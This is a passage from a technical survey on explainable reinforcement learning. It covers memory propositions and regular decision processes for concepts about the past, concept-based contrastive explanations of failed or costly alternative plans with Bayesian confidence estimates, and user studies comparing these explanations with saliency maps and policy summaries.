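Classifier errors also produce false conflicts. If there are 18 concepts, each classified with the average accuracy of the Sokoban-switch classifiers, and errors are independent, about 18% of transitions would have at least one wrong value before or after the action. The developer should therefore look for conflicts that recur.

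### Beliefs with a cutoff

A concept that compares a belief with a cutoff can fail in the same way. The robot's belief that a door is locked, for example, rose from 0.5 to 0.83 and then to 0.96 over two failed attempts. If "believes the door is locked" is true above 0.9, the first failure leaves the concept false and the second makes it true, even though the propositions before each attempt, the action and the observation are the same.

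In this example, the extra proposition "has already failed once" is enough, just as "visited-once" was. The model also needs separate effects for "the door opened" and "the door stayed shut", because the agent's beliefs depend on what it observes as well as what it does.

One extra proposition is enough only because every failure points in the same direction. In the Tiger problem, where listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time, the evidence can go back and forth. Let d be the number of growls heard on the left minus the number heard on the right. If the agent starts with no information, the odds that the tiger is on the left are

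(0.85 / 0.15)ᵈ

With a cutoff of 0.9, "believes the tiger is on the left" is true when d is at least 2. Updating this concept requires the exact value of d. An agent with d = −3 and one with d = −4 both lack the belief now, but after five growls on the left only the first will have it. The same argument applies to any two values of d. Since d can grow without limit, no finite set of true-or-false propositions can record it.

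### Adding the past to the state

Researchers in planning studied the same problem in the 1990s, when they wanted to reward agents for behavior that extends over time. For example, an office robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody had asked for it. The researchers started from the *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, where the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state.

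In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove changed this model so that the reward depends on the whole sequence of states so far, while the transitions still depend only on the current state. They called the result a *non-Markovian reward decision process*. The cost version of Sokoban-switch is an example, because the next picture follows from the current picture and the action, but the cost of a push depends on earlier visits to the hidden switch.

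Bacchus and colleagues convert such a process into an ordinary MDP by giving each state a label that summarizes the relevant history. The new process must have the same transition probabilities between the underlying states and give the same reward at every step. An optimal policy for the new process then gives an optimal policy for the original.

A one-bit label on each state is enough to reward an agent for having reached a goal at some point. Labels could instead contain the whole trajectory, but then their number would have no limit. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example with two states, one where p is true and one where it is false. The agent earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. The equivalent MDP has four states, because each original state appears once with the bit off and once with it on.

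These extra bits are *memory propositions*, propositions added to a symbolic model to record something about the past. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, define two properties that a set of them should have:

- The set is **sufficient** for a fact about the past if the fact's current value follows from the current values of the memory propositions and the ordinary ones.
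- The set is **dynamically closed** if the next value of every memory proposition follows from the current values of the memory propositions and the ordinary ones.

Sreedharan and colleagues show that a concept is sufficient for any precondition or cost that mentions it. They do not show that the vocabulary is closed, which is necessary for effects. In the hidden-switch example, visited-twice alone is sufficient for a rule about two visits, but it is not closed.

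Bacchus and colleagues also describe how to build a set with both properties. They write each fact as a formula in a temporal logic that looks backward, with operators such as "previously" (true one step ago) and "ever" (true now or at some earlier step). Then, for every part of the formula that starts with a temporal operator, they add a proposition for whether that part was true one step ago.

To apply this to the switch, let "entered" be true if the last action moved the player onto the switch cell. Then

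visited-twice = ever(entered AND previously ever(entered))

The procedure adds two memory propositions:

```
t1 = previously visited-twice
t2 = previously ever(entered)

visited-twice = t1 OR (entered AND t2)
```

The proposition t2 is visited-once delayed by one step, so the procedure derives the missing proposition from the formula alone. The next value of t2 is t2 OR entered, and the next value of t1 is the current value of visited-twice.

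Like LTLf, this logic cannot express an odd number of visits. The general remedy is to track each concept with a finite automaton and add the automaton's current state to the symbolic state. The automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the concepts it reads, so no further history is needed as long as the model can predict those concepts. The automaton for switch-on has two states, and one proposition records which one it is in.

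### Reward machines and regular decision processes

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) uses such an automaton to describe a reward function. Developers usually have to program the reward function anyway, so they can show its structure to the agent. The agent can then learn from the automaton's state as well as its own, and it can use one experience to learn what would have happened in other automaton states. A reward machine can express anything a regular expression can, including loops, so it can track whether the number of visits is odd.

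Corazza and colleagues point out that reward machines assume only the reward depends on the past. This assumption fits the cost version of the hidden switch but not the precondition version, where the past also determines whether a push succeeds.

*Regular decision processes* cover both versions. Brafman and De Giacomo, in *Regular Decision Processes*, let both the rewards and the transitions depend on the history, provided that regular expressions can describe the dependence. They write each transition rule with four parts:

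(φ, a, P′, π)

If the history satisfies the formula φ and the agent takes action a, the propositions in P′ get new values according to the probability distribution π. All other propositions stay the same. No history may satisfy the formulas of two rules for the same action, so at most one rule applies each time the agent acts.

In one of their examples, it rained, the temperature then fell below zero, and it has stayed low since. A car driving from A to B then has a 10% chance of arriving damaged and a 10% chance of being damaged without arriving. If it rained and stayed cool without frost, each probability drops to 1%. The driver could not tell which case applies from today's weather alone.

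To solve a regular decision process, Brafman and De Giacomo build an automaton for every formula and add its current state to the state of the process, which produces an ordinary MDP. If an automaton has |Q| states, log₂|Q| true-or-false propositions, rounded up, can record its current state. In the precondition version of the hidden switch, the condition "if the number of visits so far is odd" becomes the precondition switch-on. The symbolic model now refers only to the current state, as Sreedharan and colleagues wanted, and can also predict the next symbolic state.

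*Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds* (Lenaers and van Otterlo, 2021) gives an even smaller example on a three-by-three grid. An agent going east from the bottom middle cell always reaches the bottom right cell, unless it has just come from the bottom left cell, in which case the probability is only 10%. The memory proposition here could be "has just come from the left", which most users would understand immediately.

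In the gene-therapy task of Corazza and colleagues, one sequence of site visits permanently changes how the patient's symptoms develop. The task is a special case of a regular decision process. It has 2,500 combinations of position, symptom level and harm level. Adding the five-state automaton raises this to at most 12,500, and encoding the automaton's state takes three more true-or-false propositions.

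This task also has the visited-twice problem. If the vocabulary had a word for "the patient's condition has changed" but none for partial progress through the sequence, we could use it to state many preconditions and costs correctly, but not to predict whether a visit to site 4 would change the condition, because that depends on how much of the sequence the agent has completed.

### Concepts that no finite automaton can track

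Regular expressions cannot describe every fact about the past. Brafman and De Giacomo's example is a robot that earns a reward if it has served exactly as many cups of coffee as people have requested. An automaton would need a different state for every possible difference between the two counts. The belief about the tiger raises the same problem because it depends on the difference between two counts of growls.

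A similar limit applies to methods that learn the automaton. Christoffersen and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds an optimal policy only if a regular expression can describe the histories that reach the goal. They leave other goals as an open problem.

In practice, a limit on the task often makes the memory finite. Four automaton states are enough for the coffee robot if deliveries never exceed requests and there are never more than three open requests. If an episode of the Tiger problem lasts at most 100 steps, d has at most 201 possible values, which eight propositions can encode.

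Developers can also use an approximation. Brafman and De Giacomo show that for every process with hidden states, there is a regular decision process that approximates it to any chosen accuracy. In the Tiger problem, the model could stop counting at 5 in either direction, where the belief is already above 99.9%. It would then need only 11 values of d.

This approximation will rarely matter, but when it does, the explanation can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent hears eight growls on the left and then seven on the right. The correct value of d is 1, so the belief in "left" is 85%. The capped count stops at 5 and then falls to −2, which the model maps to a belief that the tiger is on the right.

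In *Regular decision processes*, the later journal version, Brafman and De Giacomo describe these processes as a model between ordinary MDPs and processes with arbitrary hidden states. A regular decision process can have a hidden state, as long as that state is a regular function of the whole history. The hidden switch qualifies because the visits determine its position, but the lock in the door does not, because the robot's history only makes some states of the lock more likely than others.

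### How the model grows

Each new true-or-false proposition can double the number of symbolic states. How many a concept needs can be hard to guess from its wording. Thiébaux and colleagues mention a robot that makes sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. If each step lasts one minute, eight hours are 480 steps, and similar facts about the pill need very different amounts of memory:

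| Concept | Memory states | Propositions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Has taken a pill at some point | 2 | 1 |
| Has taken a pill in the last 480 minutes | 481 | 9 |
| Took a pill exactly 480 minutes ago | 2⁴⁸⁰ | 480 |

For the second concept, the model only needs the time since the last pill. For the third, it has to store whether the patient took a pill in each of the last 480 minutes, because each of these minutes will eventually be exactly 480 minutes ago. It could store less if a rule made two pills in quick succession impossible. Bacchus and colleagues use the general form of this example, a reward for P having held n steps ago, to show that some tasks require 2ⁿ labels no matter how one chooses them.

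So when episodes are short, a concept that an automaton can track may need more propositions than one that no automaton can track. Tracking whether the pill was taken exactly eight hours ago takes 480 propositions, while tracking the difference between two counts over 100 steps takes eight.

How much memory a concept needs also depends on how the developer writes it. The backward-looking formulas need no more memory propositions than they have temporal operators. Brafman and De Giacomo's formulas can express more, but in the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length. They say such growth is uncommon in practice.

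Memory propositions can add more states than necessary. Suppose the robot earns a reward if it has just delivered coffee and somebody requested it two steps ago. Without memory there are four states, since a request and a delivery can each be true or false. Adding "requested one step ago" and "requested two steps ago" gives 16 states, because each proposition is part of every state, even where it is irrelevant. Bacchus and colleagues need only 12 labeled states, because the request two steps ago matters only in states where the robot has just delivered coffee.

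Each added concept multiplies the number of possible memory states. Ten concepts with three automaton states each could produce up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of every underlying state. Lenaers and van Otterlo also warn that the combined model grows quickly with the number of formulas.

Planners can avoid building every combination of state and history. The 1997 method of Bacchus and colleagues never lists the states one by one and can ignore memory that does not affect the best action. Thiébaux and colleagues add the history during the search, so the planner builds only the states it reaches.

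It also helps that an explanation system's symbolic model only has to be accurate in the region around the plan and the foil. If no trajectory in this region visits the switch more than once, the model does not need to distinguish two visits from three. It needs no memory for concepts unrelated to the question either.

### When the user has no word for the memory

A closed model can still be hard to understand. The memory propositions make its predictions correct, but users did not choose them and may have no word for them. For example, "the automaton is in state 3" would mean nothing to users.

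Sometimes a developer can build a description from words the user already knows. In the gene-therapy task, the automaton's three intermediate states mean that the agent has visited site 1, has then visited site 2, and has then returned to site 1. A user who knows the sites can understand all three states, even if they would never have thought to list them as concepts.

Some choices of propositions are easier to read than others. If a program numbers the five automaton states from 0 to 4 and stores the number in binary, one of the three resulting propositions is true after exactly one or three steps of the sequence. Using four propositions such as "has completed at least k steps" takes slightly more space but is much easier to read. For the pill, a single number, "minutes since the last pill", is easier still, but the symbolic model must then allow numbers as well as true-or-false propositions.

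The backward-looking formulas have a practical advantage because every memory proposition comes with its own definition. In the switch example, t2 means that the player had already visited the switch by the previous step. This works only if someone has written the concept as a formula.

Automata learned from data come without such definitions, and the task may not determine which memory states the user should learn about. In the hallway task, two runs of Christoffersen and colleagues' algorithm produced different automata that were both good enough for an optimal policy.

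Other kinds of memory are even further from the user's vocabulary. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) give the agent an internal state that it updates from the previous internal state, its last action and the new observation. This resembles an automaton, except that the updates can be random and the agent learns them together with its policy to earn more reward.

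Kar and colleagues report that this approach performed better across five tasks than methods that train the memory to predict future observations. But a symbolic model needs memory that predicts the user's concepts, including those that don't affect the reward. Memory trained for prediction may therefore suit explanations better, even if the agent gets less reward with it. Kar and colleagues note that accurate prediction may also require a larger memory.

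If no short description exists, the system can keep the memory proposition internal. It can still explain that a push failed because the switch was off, since that explanation uses only a named concept. But the user will have trouble predicting the next step, because the same action in what looks like the same situation will sometimes have different results. They may reasonably conclude that the game is random.

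The system could instead describe the effect less precisely, for example by saying that stepping on the switch *may* make visited-twice true. This is correct and requires no new word, but it leaves out the earlier visit, which a user needs to know about to understand why visited-twice became true this time and not the last time.

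## Explaining why the agent did not follow the user's alternative plan

A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why P instead of Q?", where P is what the agent did and Q is the foil, the alternative the user has in mind. People often leave Q unspoken. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Hilton, who argued that every why question has "an implicit *rather than* built into it". For example, someone who asks why a car took road A usually wants to know why it didn't take another road.

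Knowing which alternative the user has in mind makes the answer much shorter. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) describes a software agent that fetches coffee and explains its actions by its goals, beliefs and preferences. If a user asks why it picked up its own staff card, the full answer has six parts, including that Ann, whose office also has coffee, was out. If the user asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts are left: it had its own card, and it prefers to use that one. Winikoff also generated 1,000 random sets of goals and plans, and found that the contrastive answers stayed roughly the same length once the full answers had more than about ten parts.

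Sreedharan and colleagues (ICLR 2022) assume that the foil is a complete sequence of actions, but a user who asks "why not go left?" has named only one action. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) uses the term *contrastive plan* for a plan that includes the user's suggestion. In the Montezuma's Revenge skull example, the system can easily build such a plan by replacing the jump with "left" and keeping the other actions. But if the suggested action takes Joe to another part of the screen, the remaining actions may no longer make sense, and the system would need a planner to complete the foil.

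The system then runs the foil in the agent's own model to find out whether it fails or only costs more. If it is at least as good as the agent's plan, the system can simply switch to it. A foil may also run to the end without reaching the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues cover this case by adding a final action that works only in goal states, so that missing the goal counts as a failed action. (If actions have random results, the system can run the foil many times and explain the worst, the best or the most likely run.)

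### Searching for the missing precondition

Suppose that a is the first action of the foil that fails, and that it fails in state s_fail. The system has to find a concept that a requires and that is false in s_fail. The search goes as follows:

1. List every concept that is false in s_fail. These are the candidates.
2. Start from a state in the plan or the foil, take a short random walk, and try a in the state where the walk ends.
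3. If a works there, discard every candidate that is false in that state. If a fails, ignore the state.
4. Repeat until the sampling budget runs out or no candidates are left.

With H for the set of candidates, this is

```
start                               H = C \ C(s_fail)
for each sampled s where a works    H = H ∩ C(s)
```

If the classifiers are perfect, one state where the action works but the candidate is false is enough to rule the candidate out, since an action cannot work without its precondition. A candidate that is true in every observed state where the action works may still not be a precondition, however many states there are, because it could have been true in all of them by chance.

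Here is the search for the foil in which Joe walks left into the skull, with four invented candidates:

| Sampled state | Does "left" work? | Candidates true there | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | skull-not-on-left, not-on-lowest-platform, on-ladder, has-key |
| Middle of the highest platform, no key | Yes | skull-not-on-left, not-on-lowest-platform | skull-not-on-left, not-on-lowest-platform |
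| Halfway up a ladder | No | (ignored) | skull-not-on-left, not-on-lowest-platform |
| Lowest platform, skull on Joe's right | Yes | skull-not-on-left | skull-not-on-left |

The last state leaves only one candidate. If the random walks had never reached the far side of the skull, two would have remained, and the system might have output the explanation that Joe cannot move left on the lowest platform. The user could not have known that this was wrong without trying the move.

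The search looks for one missing concept, but real preconditions can be more complicated, such as "not next to skull or has sword" from Sreedharan and Kambhampati. Any logical formula can be rewritten as a list of clauses joined by "and", and Sreedharan and colleagues treat each clause as a new concept. The system works out each clause's value from the existing classifiers, so the user has nothing more to label. For each Montezuma screen, they added the negations of their ten concepts. Adding every "or" of two concepts would create many more candidates, since 20 concepts form 190 pairs, and each extra candidate might survive the search by luck.

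The researchers tested the search on four Montezuma foils: moving right where Joe should jump right, walking left over an edge instead of taking the ladder, walking into the skull, and, on another screen, moving down instead of waiting. An action counted as a failure if Joe died or, for any action except waiting, if he stayed where he was. In all four cases, the version of the search that allows for classifier errors took at most 500 samples to narrow the candidates to the one they expected. They had chosen the concepts themselves, so they knew the right one was on the list.

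The system reports only one missing precondition even if there are several, because research on how people explain things suggests that good explanations are selective. This can be frustrating. Suppose a Sokoban player tries to push a box with the switch off and a wall behind the box. If the system reports only the switch, the player will turn it on, come back and find that the box still doesn't move.

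### Searching for what makes the foil expensive

A foil that reaches the goal at a higher cost has no failing action to examine, and the extra cost may be spread over several steps. The system could list the cost of every step, but the user would not learn why a step was expensive. Sreedharan and colleagues instead look for concepts that guarantee a high cost. For a set of concepts K and an action a, they define the *abstract cost function* as the lowest cost of a in any state where all of K holds:

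cost_abs(K, a) = min { cost(s, a) : K ⊆ C(s) }

For K = {skull-on-left} and the attack action, this minimum is the 500 in the earlier explanation about attacking the skull. Adding concepts to K leaves fewer states to take the minimum over, so the bound can only rise or stay the same.

For a foil with actions a₁ to a_k, the system needs a set Kᵢ for each step, chosen from the concepts true at that step, such that

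cost_abs(K₁, a₁) + … + cost_abs(K_k, a_k) > cost of the agent's plan

It also tries to use as few concepts as possible, through a greedy search. The search first allows one concept per step and picks the one with the highest bound for each step. If the bounds add up to more than the cost of the agent's plan, the search stops. Otherwise it allows two concepts per step, then three, and so on.

Take the version of Sokoban-switch where a push costs 10 with the switch off and 1 with it on. The agent makes a detour to the switch, for a total cost of 10. The user's foil goes straight to the box with two moves and pushes it three times, at a true cost of 32. Suppose the system samples states where push-right works and finds:

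```
concept true at the first push     lowest sampled cost of push-right
switch-off                         10
above-switch                        1
wall-below                          1
```

The search picks switch-off, and if the other two pushes are alike, the total is 1 + 1 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 32, which exceeds 10, so one concept per step is enough. Even one push with a cost of 10 would be enough, because the other four steps at a cost of 1 each would bring the total to 14. If a push cost 10 only when the switch was off *and* there was a wall below, every single-concept bound would be 1 and the total would be 5, so the search would have to move on to pairs of concepts.

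The same limit applies to every step, so once one step needs a pair of concepts, the others may get pairs too. The search therefore does not guarantee the smallest total number of concepts.

Sampling causes a more serious problem. The system uses the lowest cost in its samples as the bound, which may be higher than the true minimum. If a pair of concepts occurs together in only one sampled state, and the push cost 10 there, the estimated bound for that pair is 10 even if neither concept matters. A state with eight true concepts has 28 pairs and 56 triples, and because the search picks the highest bound, it favors combinations that are rare in the samples. Sreedharan and colleagues partly address this by choosing the most probable set among those with the same bound. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a textbook that covers the method, suggests underestimating the observed costs when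 the classifiers are unreliable. This is safer, but it may take more concepts to prove that the foil is worse.

With 750 samples, the search found the expected explanation for both Sokoban games, with one foil in each.

### How confident the system should be

Since a wrong candidate can remain by chance, the system assigns each explanation a probability and gives the explanation only if that probability exceeds a threshold. Let π be the probability, before the system looks at a new state, that concept c is a precondition, and let p be the share of nearby states in which c is true. Suppose the action works in the new state and c is true there.

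If c is a precondition, it had to be true. If it is not, Sreedharan and colleagues assume that it is true in working states as often as anywhere else, which is p. Bayes' rule then gives

P(c is a precondition | c is true) = π / (π + p(1 − π))

If the system starts with an even chance, π = 1/2, this is 1/(1 + p). After n independent working states in which c was true every time, it is

1 / (1 + pⁿ)

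| How often the concept is true (p) | 1 state | 10 states | 100 states | 500 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.952 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.999 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |
| 90% | 0.526 | 0.741 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |
| 99% | 0.503 | 0.525 | 0.732 | 0.993 |
| 99.9% | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.525 | 0.623 |

Finding a concept in the working states is hardly evidence if it is true in almost every state, because it would have been true there anyway. But finding a rare concept in even one or two working states is hard to explain by chance.

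In Montezuma's Revenge, the average confidence was 0.504 for the three foils on the first screen and 0.860 for the one on the other screen. Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the lower figure to more common concepts. A precondition such as skull-not-on-left is common because it negates a rare concept. If the skull is on Joe's left in only 0.05% of states, p is 0.9995, and 35 working states raise the confidence from 0.5 to only 0.504.

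All of these explanations were correct, but a system that required a confidence of 0.6 would have withheld the three from the first screen, including the standard example of the skull. More random samples would help only slowly. Looking for states where the candidate is *false* and trying the action there would probably work much better, but the search does not do this because it ignores failures. If moving left worked in 80% of states and the skull were irrelevant, the probability of five failures in a row with the skull on the left would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

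The same reasoning applies to costs. Let ρ be the share of states in which an action costs at least k. If the action cost at least k in all n sampled states where c was true, the probability of the explanation rises from 0.5 to 1/(1 + ρⁿ). When half of all pushes cost 10, ten samples are enough to reach 0.999. The reported averages were 0.9996 for Sokoban-switch and 0.998 for Sokoban-cell. These averages mean that the evidence was less likely to be due to chance than in Montezuma, but not that the cost explanations were more reliable.

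#### Allowing for classifier errors

With an imperfect classifier, the system sees a detection instead of the concept itself. Let r be the probability that the classifier detects a concept that is present, and f the probability that it reports one that is absent. In a working state, it detects a true precondition with probability r and an irrelevant concept with probability

q = r·p + f·(1 − p)

The odds that c is a precondition therefore change as follows:

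```
classifier detects c            odds × r / q
classifier does not detect c    odds × (1 − r) / (1 − q)
```

Suppose p = 0.95, r = 0.99 and f = 0.02. Each detection of c multiplies the odds by 1.05, and each failure to detect it multiplies them by 0.17. One failure lowers an even chance to 15%, and it takes about 35 detections to offset it. The system drops a candidate when its probability falls below 0.01, which here takes three failures in a row. If r were exactly 1, the second multiplier would be 0, and the method would reduce to the strict rule.

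#### Where the assumptions are weak

Sreedharan and colleagues used Sokoban to test the assumption that irrelevant concepts are as common in working states as elsewhere. The largest difference was 1.8 percentage points. Even a difference this small can matter for common concepts. After 100 states, p = 0.98 gives a confidence of 0.88, while p = 0.998 gives 0.55. The corresponding assumption for costs held less well, with differences of up to 11 points.

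The researchers did not test whether concepts are independent, because many of the players' concepts were obviously related. If the vocabulary contains both "the switch is on" and "the switch cell is pink", both remain after the search and reach high confidence with the simple formula. The researchers' general formula replaces p with the probability of c given the other concepts in the state. Each concept is then almost certain given the other, so confidence in neither one rises, although both are correct.

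The sampled states aren't independent either. Neighboring steps of one random walk are similar, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 independent states would, and using the exponent n = 100 makes the resulting confidence too high.

### When the precondition is about the past

For a concept such as "has touched the key", each sample must include the trajectory that led to it. A simulator can usually restart from any saved state, but that state does not include the classifier's memory. If a random walk begins at step 40 of the plan, the system must restore the first 40 steps, or the automaton state or hidden state that summarizes them. Otherwise the classifier treats step 40 as the beginning and outputs that Joe has never touched the key, even if he touched it earlier.

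Not every concept about the past can be a precondition. In the agent's model, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so an action must have the same result after any two histories that end in the same state. If "left" works in that state and only one of the histories includes touching the key, then touching the key is not a precondition, and the search will discard it once it samples the other history. A concept about the past is useful mainly if the agent's rules depend on the past, or if the classifier receives less than the full state, as in Sokoban with a hidden switch.

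Random walks may never produce the history needed to rule out a wrong candidate precondition, because they start from the plan or the foil and share its past. If the plan touches the key at step 10, every walk that starts from a later step also has that touch in its history, so "has touched the key" will look like a precondition for any action that succeeds afterwards. Random walks also imitate purposeful play poorly. In a small Sokoban grid, a random walk tends to cross the switch cell repeatedly, while a player who knows the rules visits it once.

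The confidence formula is also less reliable, because p now depends on the length of the walk. If there is a 1% chance of touching the key at each step, the concept is true after 18% of 20-step walks and 87% of 200-step walks. Once a walk has touched the key, the concept stays true for all later steps, so a hundred working states from the rest of that walk amount to one observation about the key. With p = 0.5, one observation gives a confidence of 0.67, but counting it a hundred times gives practically 1. A false detection early in a walk would also carry over to every later state, whereas the error correction assumes that errors in different states are independent.

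Counting each walk once and starting some walks from recordings of ordinary play would help. The most informative test would compare two histories that leave the agent in the same visible situation but differ in the candidate concept, such as one visit to the hidden switch and two.

### What the user studies found

Sreedharan and colleagues ran three comparisons with people:

| Explanation | Participants | Compared with | Result |
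|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | 20 | The failing state and a note that the action cannot be executed there | 19 chose the precondition |
| Concepts that raise the cost | 20 | The exact cost of each action | 16 chose the concepts according to the main text, 14 according to the appendix |
| Missing precondition, while playing Sokoban-switch | 60, of whom 12 were excluded | Saliency map | 44 seconds to finish, against 134 |

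The first result is clear, because a split at least as uneven as 19 to 1 would occur about once in 25,000 studies if people chose at random. The second is harder to interpret because the main text and the appendix disagree. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur by chance 1.2% of the time, but one at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur 11.5% of the time, so the difference of two people determines whether there is good evidence of a preference.

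All the participants in the cost study were university students, and half knew something about AI. In the precondition study, the average age was 25, and half had taken an AI class. People like this may find "the precondition was false" a more natural explanation than other users would. They rated the completeness of the explanations only 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs. Some wanted to know what Joe could have done instead in the state where the action failed.

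The baseline in the first study was very weak. It told people that the action failed, which they could see, but not why. The study therefore shows that people prefer a reason to none, but they might have chosen a wrong reason just as readily. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared explanations that people could act on with placebo explanations and with no explanation. The actionable explanations clearly improved people's scores in the task, but ratings in the final survey did not differ significantly. The first study could have tested its explanations better by offering a false precondition next to the true one, or by asking people afterwards in which other states the action would fail.

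The researchers also showed participants a foil instead of having them supply their own. A study by Winikoff suggests this may matter. It compared contrastive explanations with full ones for a pancake robot and a rescue drone, using 104 responses. People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios, the full version in two, and neither in the other two. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered only why it did not throw the pancake into the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, which is true of both options. Winikoff thinks people may not have had throwing in mind, and recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

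Median trust was still higher with contrastive explanations, at 3.5 out of 5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.7 against 3.2 for the drone. But people who got no explanation gave medians of 3.3 and 3.5, not significantly different from either group's. In two scenarios, they were more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got full explanations.

### The comparison with saliency maps

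The third study is the most informative because it measured what people could do. Participants learned five concepts, took a quiz on them, and then played the version of Sokoban-switch where a push fails unless the switch is on. When a push failed, one group read which precondition was missing, and the other saw a saliency map made from a trained agent's network.

The group with concepts finished in an average of 44 seconds and 36 steps, and the group with saliency maps in 134 seconds and 53 steps. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 and p = 0.038). The saliency group took about 47% more steps but three times as long, so much of the extra time went into thinking about each step or studying the map. That group's average time is imprecise, with a 95% margin of 62 seconds either way, and a few very slow players could account for much of the gap. The exclusion of 12 of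 60 responses adds uncertainty, because losing more people from one group than the other can shift the averages when groups are this small.

The game has one hidden rule, and the concept-based explanation states it in words the players had just practiced. A heat map can at best draw attention to the switch. The result therefore supports telling people the rule, but it does not show that doing so requires a learned symbolic model. A replay of a successful push with the switch cell circled might have worked nearly as well.

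Other studies suggest that saliency maps are a weak baseline for comparing explanations. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, such as eating dots or losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behavior. People were right 22.5% of the time with saliency maps, compared with 25% expected from guessing. With short videos of the agent in similar situations during training, they were right 53% of the time. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) cites an earlier study in which adding saliency maps to a selection of important game states gave no benefit. People scored 37% of the maximum with the maps, compared with 50% in a similar test with images altered to show when the agent would act differently.

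By contrast, over 89% of the 63 participants in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) said that saliency maps helped them understand an agent's decisions. But Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people thought they understood an explanation and how often they were right. This is a reason to trust the Sokoban times more than the 19 votes out of 20, and to want a comparison with video.

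### Extensions and the lack of replications

No one seems to have directly replicated any of the three studies. Towers and colleagues note that researchers have done only limited work comparing explanation methods for reinforcement learning.

The closest follow-up, *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023), argues that a concept should relate to the agent's goal, which would rule out a bare fact such as "Knight in A4" in chess and, presumably, "skull on the left". One of its explanations for Connect 4 is to play column 4 because this "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row". This gives a reason for the agent's move without mentioning a foil, whereas Sreedharan and colleagues mostly explain what is wrong with the foil and demonstrate the agent's plan rather than explain it.

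Das and colleagues measured how much people's play improved after watching an expert agent with different kinds of explanations. In Connect 4, with 75 participants, concept-based explanations improved scores more than no explanation, the name of the move alone, or the move's estimated value alongside the values of all other moves. This list of values is closer to the per-action costs that Sreedharan and colleagues used as their baseline than to their cost explanations, because it does not link a high cost to a concept. Das and colleagues, however, describe it as similar to the cost explanations. The study did not include precondition explanations, which would rarely help in Connect 4, since a move is legal whenever its column has room.

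The second experiment, with 105 participants, used Lunar Lander, where the agent fires its engines many times a second. People learned significantly more only when the explanations left out less urgent concepts and grouped repeated actions, as in "for the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt". Explanations that included every relevant concept at every step did significantly worse than these shortened ones.

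Another extension, Soni (2024), accounts for differences between users. According to Saulières, it groups users into types and learns from data which explanations work for each type. A new user's type is hidden, so the system treats the choice of explanation as a decision under partial observability.

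## Policy summaries, capability descriptions and sentences built from concepts

A contrastive explanation needs a foil, but users also have questions that involve no alternative plan. For example, a person about to work next to a robot may want to know when it stops moving or what it can do. Concept classifiers also help answer such questions, because they turn a record of the agent's behavior into a table of facts in terms the user knows.

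### When does the agent do this?

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers questions about a robot's policy. To explain when the robot takes a certain action, the system collects the states where the policy chose that action and the states where it chose another. It then applies the concept classifiers to both groups and looks for a short logical formula that is true of the first group and false of the second.

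Suppose a user asks when Panama Joe jumps, and the record of his play contains these invented combinations:

| Skull on left | On lowest platform | In right half of screen | Policy's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Jump |
| Yes | Yes | No | Jump |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Something else |
| No | No | Yes or no | Something else |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | Never happened |

The first two rows differ only in the half of the screen, so the program can drop that concept, leaving "skull-on-left AND on-lowest-platform". Hayes and Shah use the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method from circuit design that repeats this merging until it finds the shortest formula. If a combination never happened, the algorithm can also assign it whichever value makes the formula shorter. If the algorithm counts the last row as jumps, the formula shrinks to "skull-on-left", which a template turns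 into the sentence "Joe jumps when the skull is on his left".

The shorter sentence is easier to remember, but it also covers platforms where the agent has never encountered the skull. A cautious system would keep the longer sentence or add that Joe's observed jumps were all on the lowest platform.

Sometimes no formula fits the agent's decisions exactly. If Joe jumps only when the skull is close, and no concept captures distance, the same combination of concepts will describe both states where he jumps and states where he keeps walking. If he jumped in 12 of 200 states with the skull on his left, the sentence "Joe jumps when the skull is on his left" would be wrong in 94% of the states it covers. The system should therefore report how often the formula holds.

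This method needs only the policy's choices, so it works for any kind of controller. Hayes and Shah applied it to handwritten rules, to reinforcement learning with a table of values, and to deep reinforcement learning. They also present it as a way for non-experts to find faults in a controller. A user who learns that a robot stops only when it has dropped a part can tell that the robot has no rule for stopping when people are nearby.

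### Examples, graphs and written summaries

Most later policy summaries show examples instead of formulas. Of the 29 works on policy summaries that Saulières lists, 13 present short sequences of states and actions. The best-known method, HIGHLIGHTS, looks for states where the choice of action matters most and shows what happened just before and after them. The usual measure of importance is

I(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

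Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will get by taking action a in state s and then following its policy. Users who watch these clips have to find the pattern themselves, and may find a different one in other clips.

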